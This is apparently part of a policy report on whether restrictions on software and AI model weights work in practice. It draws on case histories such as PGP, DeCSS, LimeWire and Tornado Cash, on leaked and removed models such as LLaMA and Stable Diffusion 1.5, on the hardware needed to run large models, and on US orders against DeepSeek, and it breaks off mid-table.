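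These accounts may have been poor substitutes because they depended on the banned outlets for stories. The study offers some support for this. The share of EU users' tweets about the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17 percent, which suggests that RT and Sputnik had been influencing what others tweeted about. If so, the ban reduced S along with access to the original, and the rule needs a further condition that a substitute must keep working without the banned supplier. An unofficial antivirus program that copies Kaspersky's threat data would not meet this condition, but a complete copy of a standalone program would.

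Alternatively, most of these users may have cared little about RT or Sputnik and simply shared whatever they saw. V would then have been low from the start, and they would have had little reason to look for a replacement. The tweets are not enough to settle this, because they include only public posts, not what people read through a VPN or shared on Telegram.

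## Case histories of software that runs without its maker's servers

A complete copy of a standalone program works as well as the original, so people who have one can keep using it after a court or government stops its maker. American authorities have acted against several such programs since the early 1990s, and none of them disappeared. The restrictions had more effect on how easy the programs were to use, who maintained them, and whether law-abiding companies would deal with them. Napster, the one program in the table that needed its maker's server, stopped working when that server shut down.

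| Program | Action | Target | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Export investigation, closed 1996 | Author | No count of users |
| DeCSS | Injunctions, January and August 2000 | A magazine and its publisher | No count of copies |
| Napster | Injunction, 2001 | Company running the index | Service ended |
| LimeWire | Injunction, October 2010 | Company making the program | US file-sharing fell from 12% to 9% of internet users in one quarter |
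| Tornado Cash | Sanctions, August 2022 | The program and its website | Weekly transactions fell 72% |

### PGP and the export rules

The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, for free in 1991. Two people who have it can exchange messages that nobody else can read, without relying on any company. Someone soon posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and it spread abroad. The US government classed such software as a munition, and Charles Arthur reported in The Independent that exporting it without a licence carried up to 51 months in prison.

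Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He always said that he had not put the program on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer said Zimmermann had given it to friends and wanted people to pass it around. The government dropped the case in January 1996, when PGP was already available worldwide, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

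The decision did not change the law. In a mailing-list post, Declan McCullagh (1996) relayed the prosecutor's warning to the press: "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export."

In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a printed book. To stop the book from leaving the country, the government would have had to argue in court that printed pages were munitions. According to the blog phreak.fm (2026), a reader anywhere could have scanned the book and had a working program within hours, but that estimate is optimistic. When European volunteers scanned the books for a later version in 1997, the job took more than 70 people over 1,000 hours, by the project's own account. They only had to do it once, because everyone else could copy the result. Prosecutors never explained their decision, so it is unclear whether the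 book forced the government to give up.

The export rules had more effect on companies. Netscape, for example, offered foreign customers a version of its browser with 40-bit encryption keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the American version had 2⁸⁸ times as many possible keys. Anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could use PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser.

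### What *Bernstein* settled about code as speech

As a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. US export rules required him to submit his ideas for review, register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence, according to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. He sued, arguing that the rules violated the First Amendment.

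In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with Bernstein. They treated source code as a language programmers use to exchange ideas, and the licensing rules as censorship in advance. The rules were especially vulnerable because officials could refuse a licence with almost no judicial review. But the majority also stressed that not all software is expression, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes.

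One judge in the majority had reservations. Internet Library reports that Judge Bright joined it because source code carries "communication between computer programmers", but saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that such code is often not expressive. He suggested the Supreme Court might need to settle the question.

In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order (1999) withdrew the May opinion. The government then loosened its rules on publicly available source code in January 2000, and the case ended without a new appeals ruling. The May opinion lost its legal force after less than five months, though people still cite *Bernstein* as the case that made code protected speech. A better authority is *Junger v. Daley*, in which another federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment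 protects source code.

Neither case offers much guidance on AI model weights. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, which was Judge Bright's reason for protecting it. Nobody can read billions of parameters that way, although researchers study them with special tools. A developer could argue that publishing weights communicates research, but a court that accepted this could still uphold a restriction, as the DeCSS case shows.

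### DeCSS and the ban on links

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. DeCSS, a small program that appeared online in 1999, removes the encryption. The studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, under an American law against distributing tools that break copy protection.

On 20 January 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS. They obeyed but kept linking to other websites that carried it, which they called electronic civil disobedience, and Corley urged more sites to post copies. In August, after a trial, the court also banned them from knowingly linking to such sites. The Second Circuit (2001) upheld both bans. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but reasoned that the order targeted DeCSS's function of decrypting DVDs and not any idea the code expressed.

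The ban on links was the more controversial part because it stopped a magazine from telling readers where to find the program it was reporting on. Hilden (2001) criticised the logic of applying the ban to journalists. The ban also shows how far a court may have to go once copies are on many sites. The judge could not practically order every site to delete DeCSS, so he made it harder to find.

Opponents of the ruling printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem, and one enthusiast found a prime number whose digits encoded it. No reliable count of the copies exists, so we can't say whether the injunction reduced or increased their number. But DVD decryption survived, and the free video player VLC can still play encrypted discs with a separately written library.

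Companies had a harder time surviving bans. 321 Studios, an American firm that sold DVD-copying software in shops, closed in 2004 after courts barred it from selling the software. People could still copy DVDs, but they had to find and set up a free tool themselves.

### Napster, LimeWire and the fall in file-sharing

Napster's users kept their music on their own computers, but a central server held the index of who had which song. After a federal court ordered the company to keep copyrighted songs off the system, Napster took the service offline in July 2001. The tens of millions of people who still had the program could no longer use it to find songs.

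LimeWire had no central index. Copies of the program connected to one another and passed search requests along, so the network could keep running without the company. In October 2010 Judge Kimba Wood ordered the company to disable the program's file-sharing functions, according to MediaPost's *Fewer Web Users Getting Music From P2P Networks*. The company could disable recent versions remotely, but older ones kept working. LimeWire's source code was also public, so others could release modified versions. One, FrostWire, already existed, and an anonymous developer released a "Pirate Edition" within weeks of the order.

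In a January 2011 survey of 5,549 American consumers, the research firm NPD found that 9 percent of internet users had downloaded music from file-sharing networks in the last quarter of 2010, down from 16 percent in late 2007. TechSpot's *Just 9% of US internet users were P2P music pirates* reports that NPD considered the LimeWire shutdown one of the main causes. SiliconANGLE's *NPD Group Believes Shuttering LimeWire has Caused Dip in American P2P Piracy* (2011) objects that the comparison does not show how much of the fall came before the shutdown.

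*Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* gives the share as 12 percent in the third quarter of 2010, just before the order, so the order can't have caused the first 4 points of the 7-point fall. Those 4 points took eleven quarters, or about 0.4 points a quarter, while the other 3 took a single quarter. At the earlier pace, the share would have been about 11.6 percent at the end of 2010. The order could therefore account for about 2.6 points, a little over a third of the total fall.

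Legal streaming is a poor explanation for the sudden 3-point drop in late 2010. Spotify did not open in the United States until July 2011. YouTube and the online radio service Pandora were already popular and may have contributed to the slow decline since 2007, but neither changed enough in late 2010 to explain the sudden drop.

Some LimeWire users moved to modified copies of the program or to rival programs. MacTech's *With LimeWire shuttered peer to peer music sharing declines* (2011) gives each program's share of the people who downloaded music through peer-to-peer programs. Those people made up 12 percent of American internet users in the third quarter and 9 percent in the fourth, so multiplying a program's share by the figure for that quarter gives its share of all American internet users.

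| Program | Third quarter 2010 | Fourth quarter 2010 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimeWire | 6.7% | 2.9% | −3.8 |
| FrostWire | 1.2% | 1.9% | +0.7 |
| uTorrent | 1.0% | 1.1% | +0.1 |

FrostWire and uTorrent together gained only about a fifth of what LimeWire lost, although FrostWire was nearly the same program. Many people apparently did not bother to look for FrostWire. This fits research on piracy websites, in which small obstacles put off casual users.

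The estimate could be too high or too low. LimeWire worked normally for most of October, so the fourth-quarter figures miss part of the order's effect. They also end too early to show whether people found FrostWire later. Some people may have been less willing to admit to file-sharing just after a court shut down the best-known program.

### How Tornado Cash survived without its makers

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of payments maintained by thousands of independent computers. Anyone can look up every payment between two addresses. Tornado Cash is a set of programs stored on the ledger that hides who paid whom. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), and attaches a scrambled version of a secret number. Later the user proves mathematically that they know the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the program pays 1 ETH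 to a new address. If 1,000 different people have money deposited, an observer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing whose money came out.

The developers gave up control of these pools in 2020, through a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could change or remove the pool programs, according to Willett (2024) in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The developers could not have complied with an order like the one EchoStar received, which required it to disable products it had already sold.

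On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the program since 2019. Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports that the North Korean hacking group Lazarus stole more than $455 million of that.

The main websites for using Tornado Cash went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges began blocking transactions involving its addresses. Major wallet apps removed access or displayed warnings. People who knew how could still send commands directly to the pools. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) estimates that daily deposits fell by about 83 percent, but 487 addresses still deposited 47,056.8 ETH, worth $62.6 million, by 1 October. They averaged nearly $130,000 each, so at least some of the remaining users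 were moving large sums.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) tracked the Ethereum pools until December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses using the program also dropped and stayed low.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports a larger fall, of more than 90 percent within a month on each of three blockchains. But its average for Ethereum before the sanctions, more than 3,800 deposits a week, is too high. The paper counts 201,751 Ethereum deposits up to June 2025. Even if all of them had come before the sanctions, the average from January 2020 to the sanctions would have been only about 1,500 a week. The 3,800 figure probably describes a busy period, so 72 percent is the better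 estimate of the lasting fall in Ethereum transactions.

The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a larger pool can hide its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances fell at first and recovered in 2023, and that every pool except the one for 100 ETH deposits ended up larger than before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ETH before the sanctions, lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and continued to shrink. Their own transaction totals do not support this. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits for each pool and multiplying by its deposit size gives the amount left in June 2025:

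(4,139 × 0.1) + (2,944 × 1) + (1,531 × 10) + (1,294 × 100) ≈ 148,000 ETH

That is roughly a quarter less than before the sanctions, and much closer to what Brownworth and colleagues describe. Some of this money may belong to people who lost their secret numbers or were afraid to withdraw. But fear of withdrawing could not make a balance grow, so some people must have resumed leaving money in Tornado Cash.

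### Who stopped using it, and who kept it running

The fall in transactions probably overstates the fall in money laundering, although none of these studies separates criminal from lawful use. Lawful users had the most reason to stop when using Tornado Cash became illegal, since North Korean hackers were already breaking American law. The six Americans who sued over the sanctions had lawful reasons to use the program. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used it to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment to him. Molly White, who writes about cryptocurrency, quotes the appeals court's remark that the sanctions did not block the North Koreans from retrieving their money.

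Tornado Cash still depended on companies that process Ethereum transactions. About every 12 seconds, the network adds a batch of transactions, called a block, to its ledger, and a payment takes effect when it enters a block. Specialised firms called builders assemble most blocks, and proposers choose which block to add next. Twelve builders produced about 79 percent of the blocks that Brownworth and colleagues studied, so a government would seem to have few firms to pressure.

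But a user needs only one willing builder. If builders who exclude Tornado Cash produce 90 percent of blocks, a payment still gets into one block in ten and waits two minutes on average:

12 seconds ÷ 0.10 = 120 seconds

Tornado Cash transactions are seriously delayed only if nearly all builders refuse them. Several large builders began excluding them after a federal judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, but two others then produced over half of the blocks that included them. According to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), blocks containing Tornado Cash payments paid proposers 15 to 23 percent less than other blocks. The proposers who accepted these blocks were probably acting on principle, so fear of losing income would not have changed their minds.

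In November 2024 the appeals court reversed the 2023 ruling. OFAC had relied on IEEPA, a law that lets the government block foreign-owned property and that was also the basis for the 2020 orders on TikTok and WeChat. Judge Willett wrote that the unchangeable pools were not property, because nobody could own them or exclude anyone from using them. He added that Congress could update the law to cover such software. This protection would probably not cover most AI models, since their developers usually claim ownership of the weights and license them.

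The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025 and told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that there was nothing left to decide. The judge still ruled that the designation had been unlawful and barred its enforcement, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). Weekly counts by Cristodaro and colleagues show no visible recovery in transactions over the next three months, although their summary mentions a partial one.

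The developers still faced prosecution after the program became legal to use again. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025) notes that the jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. The conviction could not affect the pools, but it gives other programmers a reason not to build or maintain this kind of software.

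### Programs that need other users

LimeWire and Tornado Cash, the two standalone programs with measured declines, both work better when more people use them. A file-sharing program finds fewer songs when users leave, and a mixer hides its users less well when fewer people deposit money. Under the rule from the experiments on blocked services, people evade a restriction if V − S > C. An order against such a program raises C, the trouble of using it, and each person who gives up then lowers V, the program's value to everyone else.

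DeCSS decrypts a disc equally well if nobody else has a copy, and a downloaded AI model also works without other users. LimeWire and Tornado Cash depend on other users, so the falls recorded for them probably overstate what a similar order would do to the use of models people already have. Leaked AI models are a closer comparison.

People who run their own models still depend on others for new versions and for the software that runs them. FrostWire lasted because volunteers kept updating it after LimeWire's company had to stop. If a restriction deters the people who maintain models and the software for running them, old copies will still run but will fall behind the models that companies can legally offer. In terms of the rule, S rises while V stays the same, and fewer people will think the old copy is worth the trouble.

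## Copies of AI models after leaks and removals

Developers and hosts have tried several times to withdraw AI models that were already public. They usually managed to remove the official download, but copies survived elsewhere. A surviving copy matters less when the model is large, because fewer people can run it.

### LLaMA, GPT-4chan and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the weights, which let people download them from others who already had copies. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that carried the weights or helped people get them, including the model host Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub.

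By the time GitHub received its notice in late March, others were already building on the leaked model. On 10 March a programmer released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, made by training that model further on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Stanford soon closed its public demonstration of Alpaca, but the examples and the training code stayed online.

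Meta's notices could not reach people who were sharing the torrent. Their legal basis was also uncertain, because copyright may not protect numbers that a computer set during training. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a better family of models that most companies could use commercially. After that, few people had a reason to look for the leaked files, so we can't tell how much the notices would have reduced long-term use.

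As a joke, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an AI model, GPT-4chan, on several years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He released it in June 2022 and also used bots to post its output on the board, about 15,000 messages in a day. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, came to regard it as harmful. The company first restricted access and soon disabled downloads. People had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and someone put a copy on the Internet Archive that same month.

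The removal of GPT-4chan was probably the most effective one, although nobody counted users before or after. Most people who looked for the model on Hugging Face would have found a page without files and given up, and better models soon replaced it anyway. But Kilcher had started from a public model, GPT-J, and the 4chan posts he trained it on were available as a research dataset, so anyone with the right hardware could have made a close equivalent without finding a copy.

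Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from text, had many more users. The American company Runway published it in October 2022 under a licence that let others redistribute it. In late August 2024 Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face without explanation. Users quickly put up copies, called mirrors, but programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address.

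*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) puts the model's downloads on Hugging Face at over 3 million a month around January 2025. Runway's own page was gone, so these downloads must have come from mirrors. A program on a rented server may download the model every time it starts, so the number of people downloading it may have been lower. Still, with that many downloads, the model had clearly not become hard to find.

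Nobody seems to have published a new check of all three models in 2026, but the copies still can't be recalled. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* quotes the International AI Safety Report that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A determined person can probably still find the original LLaMA or GPT-4chan, but few would bother, because far better models of the same size are free and legal.

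### Models that do disappear

Three famous models are a poor sample because famous models have many users, any of whom may have kept a copy. Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, notes that when an author deletes a model nobody else has saved, the files are gone. Pinokio, which makes software for running AI models at home, says publishers have changed their minds and taken models down many times. It offers an app that copies a whole Hugging Face repository into the user's own account after they paste its address and click a button. The new copy is still on Hugging Face, so it protects the user if the publisher deletes the original, but not if Hugging Face is ordered to remove the model.

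LibreAGI, the subject of Park's article, is a members-only archive meant to survive the loss of a host. Members share the files by torrent and earn four times the usual credit for keeping the only remaining copy of a model. A public catalogue lists each file's original source and includes the technical data another site would need to restart the sharing if LibreAGI closed.

On 30 November 2026 the archive listed 33 models, none larger than 84.5 gigabytes. All the originals were still on Hugging Face the next day, so the archive has not yet had to replace a deleted model. The catalogue doesn't show how many members hold each model.

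### How much people copy and modify

Before Civitai banned models of real people, Hawkins and colleagues searched the site for models tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. That is about 433 downloads per model, so it is unsurprising that many survived the ban. The hundred most popular accounted for just under 10 percent of the downloads, so removing only the best-known models would have left most of the use unaffected.

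These models are easy to make. Hawkins and colleagues found makers who said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, a model could be made in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. About half of the 2,804 people who had uploaded a celebrity model had shared only one, but one user had uploaded 975. Banning the most active accounts, as the researchers suggest, would slow the flow of new models but would not stop someone from training a model of a particular person at home. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all these models totaled about $1,500.

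Hugging Face is much larger, with 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). In July, more than 6,500 models there carried a tag such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning someone had removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That is about 0.2 percent of the total, but most repositories hold small or specialised models that never had such training, and some uploaders don't use the tags.

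Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to August 2026, the largest share of any country. The figure comes from the company's chief executive. In LibreAGI's much smaller collection, 30 of the 33 entries are from the Qwen family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

Some American products also run on Chinese models under another name. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* that by April 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged that its latest product was based on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A programmer could therefore have relied on a Chinese model without choosing one. If Hugging Face had deleted Moonshot's page, Anysphere would still have had its own modified copy.

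### Why a list of names or files misses derivative models

Renaming a file defeats the simplest kind of ban list, a list of forbidden model names. Civitai models, for example, reappeared under names such as "Test model".

A list of file fingerprints works better against exact copies. Each fingerprint is a short string that a hash function computes from a file, and two different files practically never produce the same string. 404 Media found that the website that indexed the deleted Civitai models let people search by this string, which suggests that many of the re-uploaded files were exact copies. Hugging Face could probably have used the same strings to find and delete them.

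Changing one number among the billions in a model file gives the file a completely different fingerprint. So does converting it to another format or compressing it, which people do routinely to make a model fit their machine. If volunteers publish a banned model at five levels of compression in four formats, a list of banned fingerprints needs 20 new entries, and more whenever someone repeats the work with different settings.

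Adapters are harder still to match, because they contain none of the original's numbers. About 80 percent of the celebrity models on Civitai carried the tag for low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the adapter needs:

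2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

That is 0.8 percent of the original. The adapter does nothing without W, so a person needs both files, but a host can distribute the adapter without storing the banned model. Developers used a similar method in 2023 to avoid distributing Meta's weights. Vicuna's developers, who based their chatbot on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, and users added these to their own copies of LLaMA.

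An investigator who has both the original model and a suspected copy can compare their weights directly. Further training usually changes most weights only slightly, so a close match is strong evidence that one model came from the other.

| Derivative | Name list | Fingerprint list | Comparison of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Compressed copy | Catches it if the name stays | Misses it | Usually catches it |
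| Model with further training | Catches it if the name stays | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| Adapter alone | Catches it if it names its base model | Misses it | Misses it |
| Blend of several models | Often misses it | Misses it | Catches some |
| Model trained on another's answers | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The last kind of copy comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model has its own weights, so only its behaviour can show that it is a copy. Similar behaviour is weak evidence of copying, since both models may have learned from the same web pages.

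The developer of the stronger model can instead look for suspicious customers. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among so many legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in a haystack. Accusations can also be hard to settle afterwards. American officials alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on output from Anthropic's Fable 5. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot denied this, and that the researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates left too little time for Fable 5 to have made a difference.

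Hugging Face's own removals have been uneven. In early October 2026 it took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Another version by the same uploader, also with its safeguards removed, was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions. A third version, from a different account, whose description said it was built for offensive cybersecurity, was also still available. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only one. Its policy prohibits models designed for attacks, but it is hard to say whether a general model without safeguards was designed for any particular purpose.

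A host can check all its files when it knows exactly what to look for. In November a security researcher scanned every public repository on Hugging Face and found five with hidden malicious content, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Hugging Face disabled them, but a copy of one stayed up on Ollama, another model host, according to Faisal. Descent from a banned model is harder to recognise than a Windows program attached to the end of a model file, and a ban would also have to define in law how much a derivative must share with the original.

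### What running a model takes

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, in a format that uses about 4 bits for each. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the weights fill:

2,800,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400,000,000,000 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The same calculation for a model with 8 billion parameters gives 4 gigabytes.

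| | Kimi K3 | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Download at 1 gigabit per second | 3.1 hours | 32 seconds |
| Storage | A 2-terabyte drive | A memory stick |
| Hardware for quick answers | At least ten 141-gigabyte processors | A laptop |

Getting and keeping Kimi K3 is therefore well within a private person's means, even if a slower home connection takes a day or more. Running it is much harder. To answer quickly, the weights have to be in the fast memory of specialised processors, and Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes:

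1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9

Ten processors would hold the weights with almost no memory left over. The model also needs working memory for the text it is handling, and the amount it needs grows with the length of the conversation.

The real requirement is somewhat higher. Thunder Compute, which rents out such processors, estimates that the model takes up about 1.56 terabytes in memory. The 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, and developers often keep some parts at higher precision. At 1.56 terabytes, the weights alone need 12 H200s. These usually come eight to a server, so the user needs two servers.

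Kimi K3 seems able to run on a single server with the newest hardware, so Thunder Compute's statement that it requires several connected servers appears out of date. Hugging Face's page lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 processors as compatible. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total (288 gigabytes each), enough for the model and some working memory. Such a server probably costs several hundred thousand dollars, which a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford but very few individuals could.

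Someone willing to wait can manage with less. Kimi K3 consists of many specialised parts and uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, the word or piece of a word that it produces at each step. At 4 bits each, that means reading 52 gigabytes per token. A fast drive in a home computer can read about 10 gigabytes a second:

52 ÷ 10 = 5.2 seconds per token

A 1,000-token answer would take almost an hour and a half, and Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning first, which can take many times longer than the answer. A server with enough ordinary memory, reading at 500 gigabytes a second, could produce almost 10 tokens a second at best. Hobbyists have already run Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, in a similar way. A home-built machine with 384 gigabytes of memory, costing around $4,000, can run a heavily compressed version at about 10 tokens a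 second.

### What hosts control

According to Thunder Compute, a hosted service is the only practical way for most teams to use Kimi K3. If a government ordered the hosts in its territory to stop offering the model, most local users would lose access immediately, as TikTok's users did when its servers went offline. The weights would remain on thousands of drives, but most of the people who own those drives could do very little with them.

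Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that bad actors would not easily obtain a banned model, because they would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can cover all of these.

The argument is mostly right for Kimi K3, but it has two gaps. First, Moonshot sells access from China, and hosts in other countries could do the same, so an American with a VPN and a foreign means of payment might still be able to use the model. Second, a customer could rent processors from a cloud company and load a private copy of the weights. The company would see that the customer had rented 16 powerful processors, but many customers do that for lawful reasons. To find out which model was running, it would have to inspect the customer's machine or take the customer's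 word.

The argument is much weaker for the 8-billion-parameter model, because its users need a host only for the half-minute download and never need a cloud company. Removing the model from Hugging Face would still deter casual users who had not yet downloaded it, much as LimeWire's closure reduced file-sharing, but many of them would download a similar model from the same site.

In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI processors, agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest model host, for $12.9 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's hardware. That promise does not bind governments. If the sale closes, the American government could press one company about both the weights and the machines that run them.

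### Compression and better small models

Compression brings large models closer to what home users can run, but only by a limited factor. At 2 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 700 gigabytes and fit on five H200s. Its answers would get worse, probably by more than most models' would, because Moonshot already trained it to work at 4 bits, which left less spare precision to discard. Going from the once-common 16 bits to 2 shrinks a model eightfold, but Kimi K3 is 350 times as large as the 8-billion-parameter model.

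Improvements in small models can close more of that gap. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in May 2020. In February 2023 Meta reported that the LLaMA model with 13 billion did better on most tests, so the size needed for that level of performance had fallen by a factor of 13.5 in 33 months. This amounts to halving about every nine months. At the same pace, a model with 8 billion parameters would match today's Kimi K3 in about six years:

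log₂ 350 ≈ 8.5 halvings, and 8.5 × 9 months ≈ 76 months

One comparison is weak evidence for a forecast. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on little text for its size, which made it unusually easy to improve on. But developers can now train small models on the answers of much stronger ones, which may make progress faster. Small models also tend to know fewer facts than large ones with similar test scores, so they may not perform as well in every use.

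The largest open-weight models are still growing. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2.6, which Moonshot released three months earlier. The best open model may therefore stay too large for home computers for years, even as each ability becomes available on them. If a government wants to keep people from using a model to write code that breaks into web browsers, an order to hosts can work while only a model of Kimi K3's size can write such code. Once a laptop model can too, the same order will affect only people who have not yet downloaded a copy.

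## Government orders and proposals on AI models since 2025

American officials have discussed restricting Chinese AI models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but few restrictions have taken effect. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but businesses and private users can keep them. China has drafted export rules that could limit which models its companies publish. The table gives the latest known status of each main measure and the earlier case it most resembles.

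| Measure | Status | Who has to act | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from US civilian agencies | Issued July 2026, published October | Agencies and their suppliers | Kaspersky directive, 2017 |
| Entity List additions | Approved by a panel in 2025, still on hold in June 2026 | Companies that supply Chinese labs | Listing of Kaspersky's British company |
| Liability for hosts of Chinese models | Shelved in 2025, revived in July 2026 | Model hosts | TikTok law, 2024 |
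| Supply-chain rules for Chinese models | Shelved in 2025, revived in July 2026 | Suppliers and hosts | Kaspersky order, 2024 |
| Senator Hawley's bill | Introduced January 2025, not passed | Importers, including users | PGP investigation |
| Chinese export controls | Draft, comments closed 15 November 2026 | Chinese developers | US encryption export rules |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Companies that offer the apps | Civitai's ban on models of real people |

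### The order to remove DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes its terms. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove the products they already have or ask for an exception. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already addressed DeepSeek's use in some of them. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order is not a general ban on use by private businesses or individuals.

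Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the act to the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. The act created an interagency council that can recommend keeping a supplier out of federal systems. According to the National Law Review, federal contracts issued after 4 December 2023 had to include clauses about orders under the act, but the first order, against the software company Acronis, came only in September 2025.

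DeepSeek would probably find the order hard to overturn in court. The government is choosing what runs on its own machines, so nobody loses a way to communicate, as WeChat's users would have under the 2020 ban. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court already read the 2018 act broadly when it backed the Defense Department's removal of the American AI company Anthropic from its supply chain.

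An agency that wanted an exception had to ask within 60 days of the order and show, for example, that removal would harm an essential task. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the days. Agencies may have received the order privately in July, but a contractor who first read it in October could have been too late to help a customer apply.

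Most of the reasons the department gave apply only to DeepSeek's own app and servers. It warned that the service collects personal data and may track users, that prompts typed by officials could end up in China, and that the iPhone app has serious security flaws. An agency that runs R1's weights on its own computers avoids these problems. The only reason that applies to the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A security researcher found hidden malicious content in five models on Hugging Face in November, which shows that this is possible, but not that DeepSeek's models contain any.

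The order extends beyond the app to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Bot Mutiny's account does not define that phrase, which could describe very different products.

| What a contractor sells | Sends data to DeepSeek? | How an agency could find out |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that passes prompts to DeepSeek's servers | Yes | Inspect network traffic |
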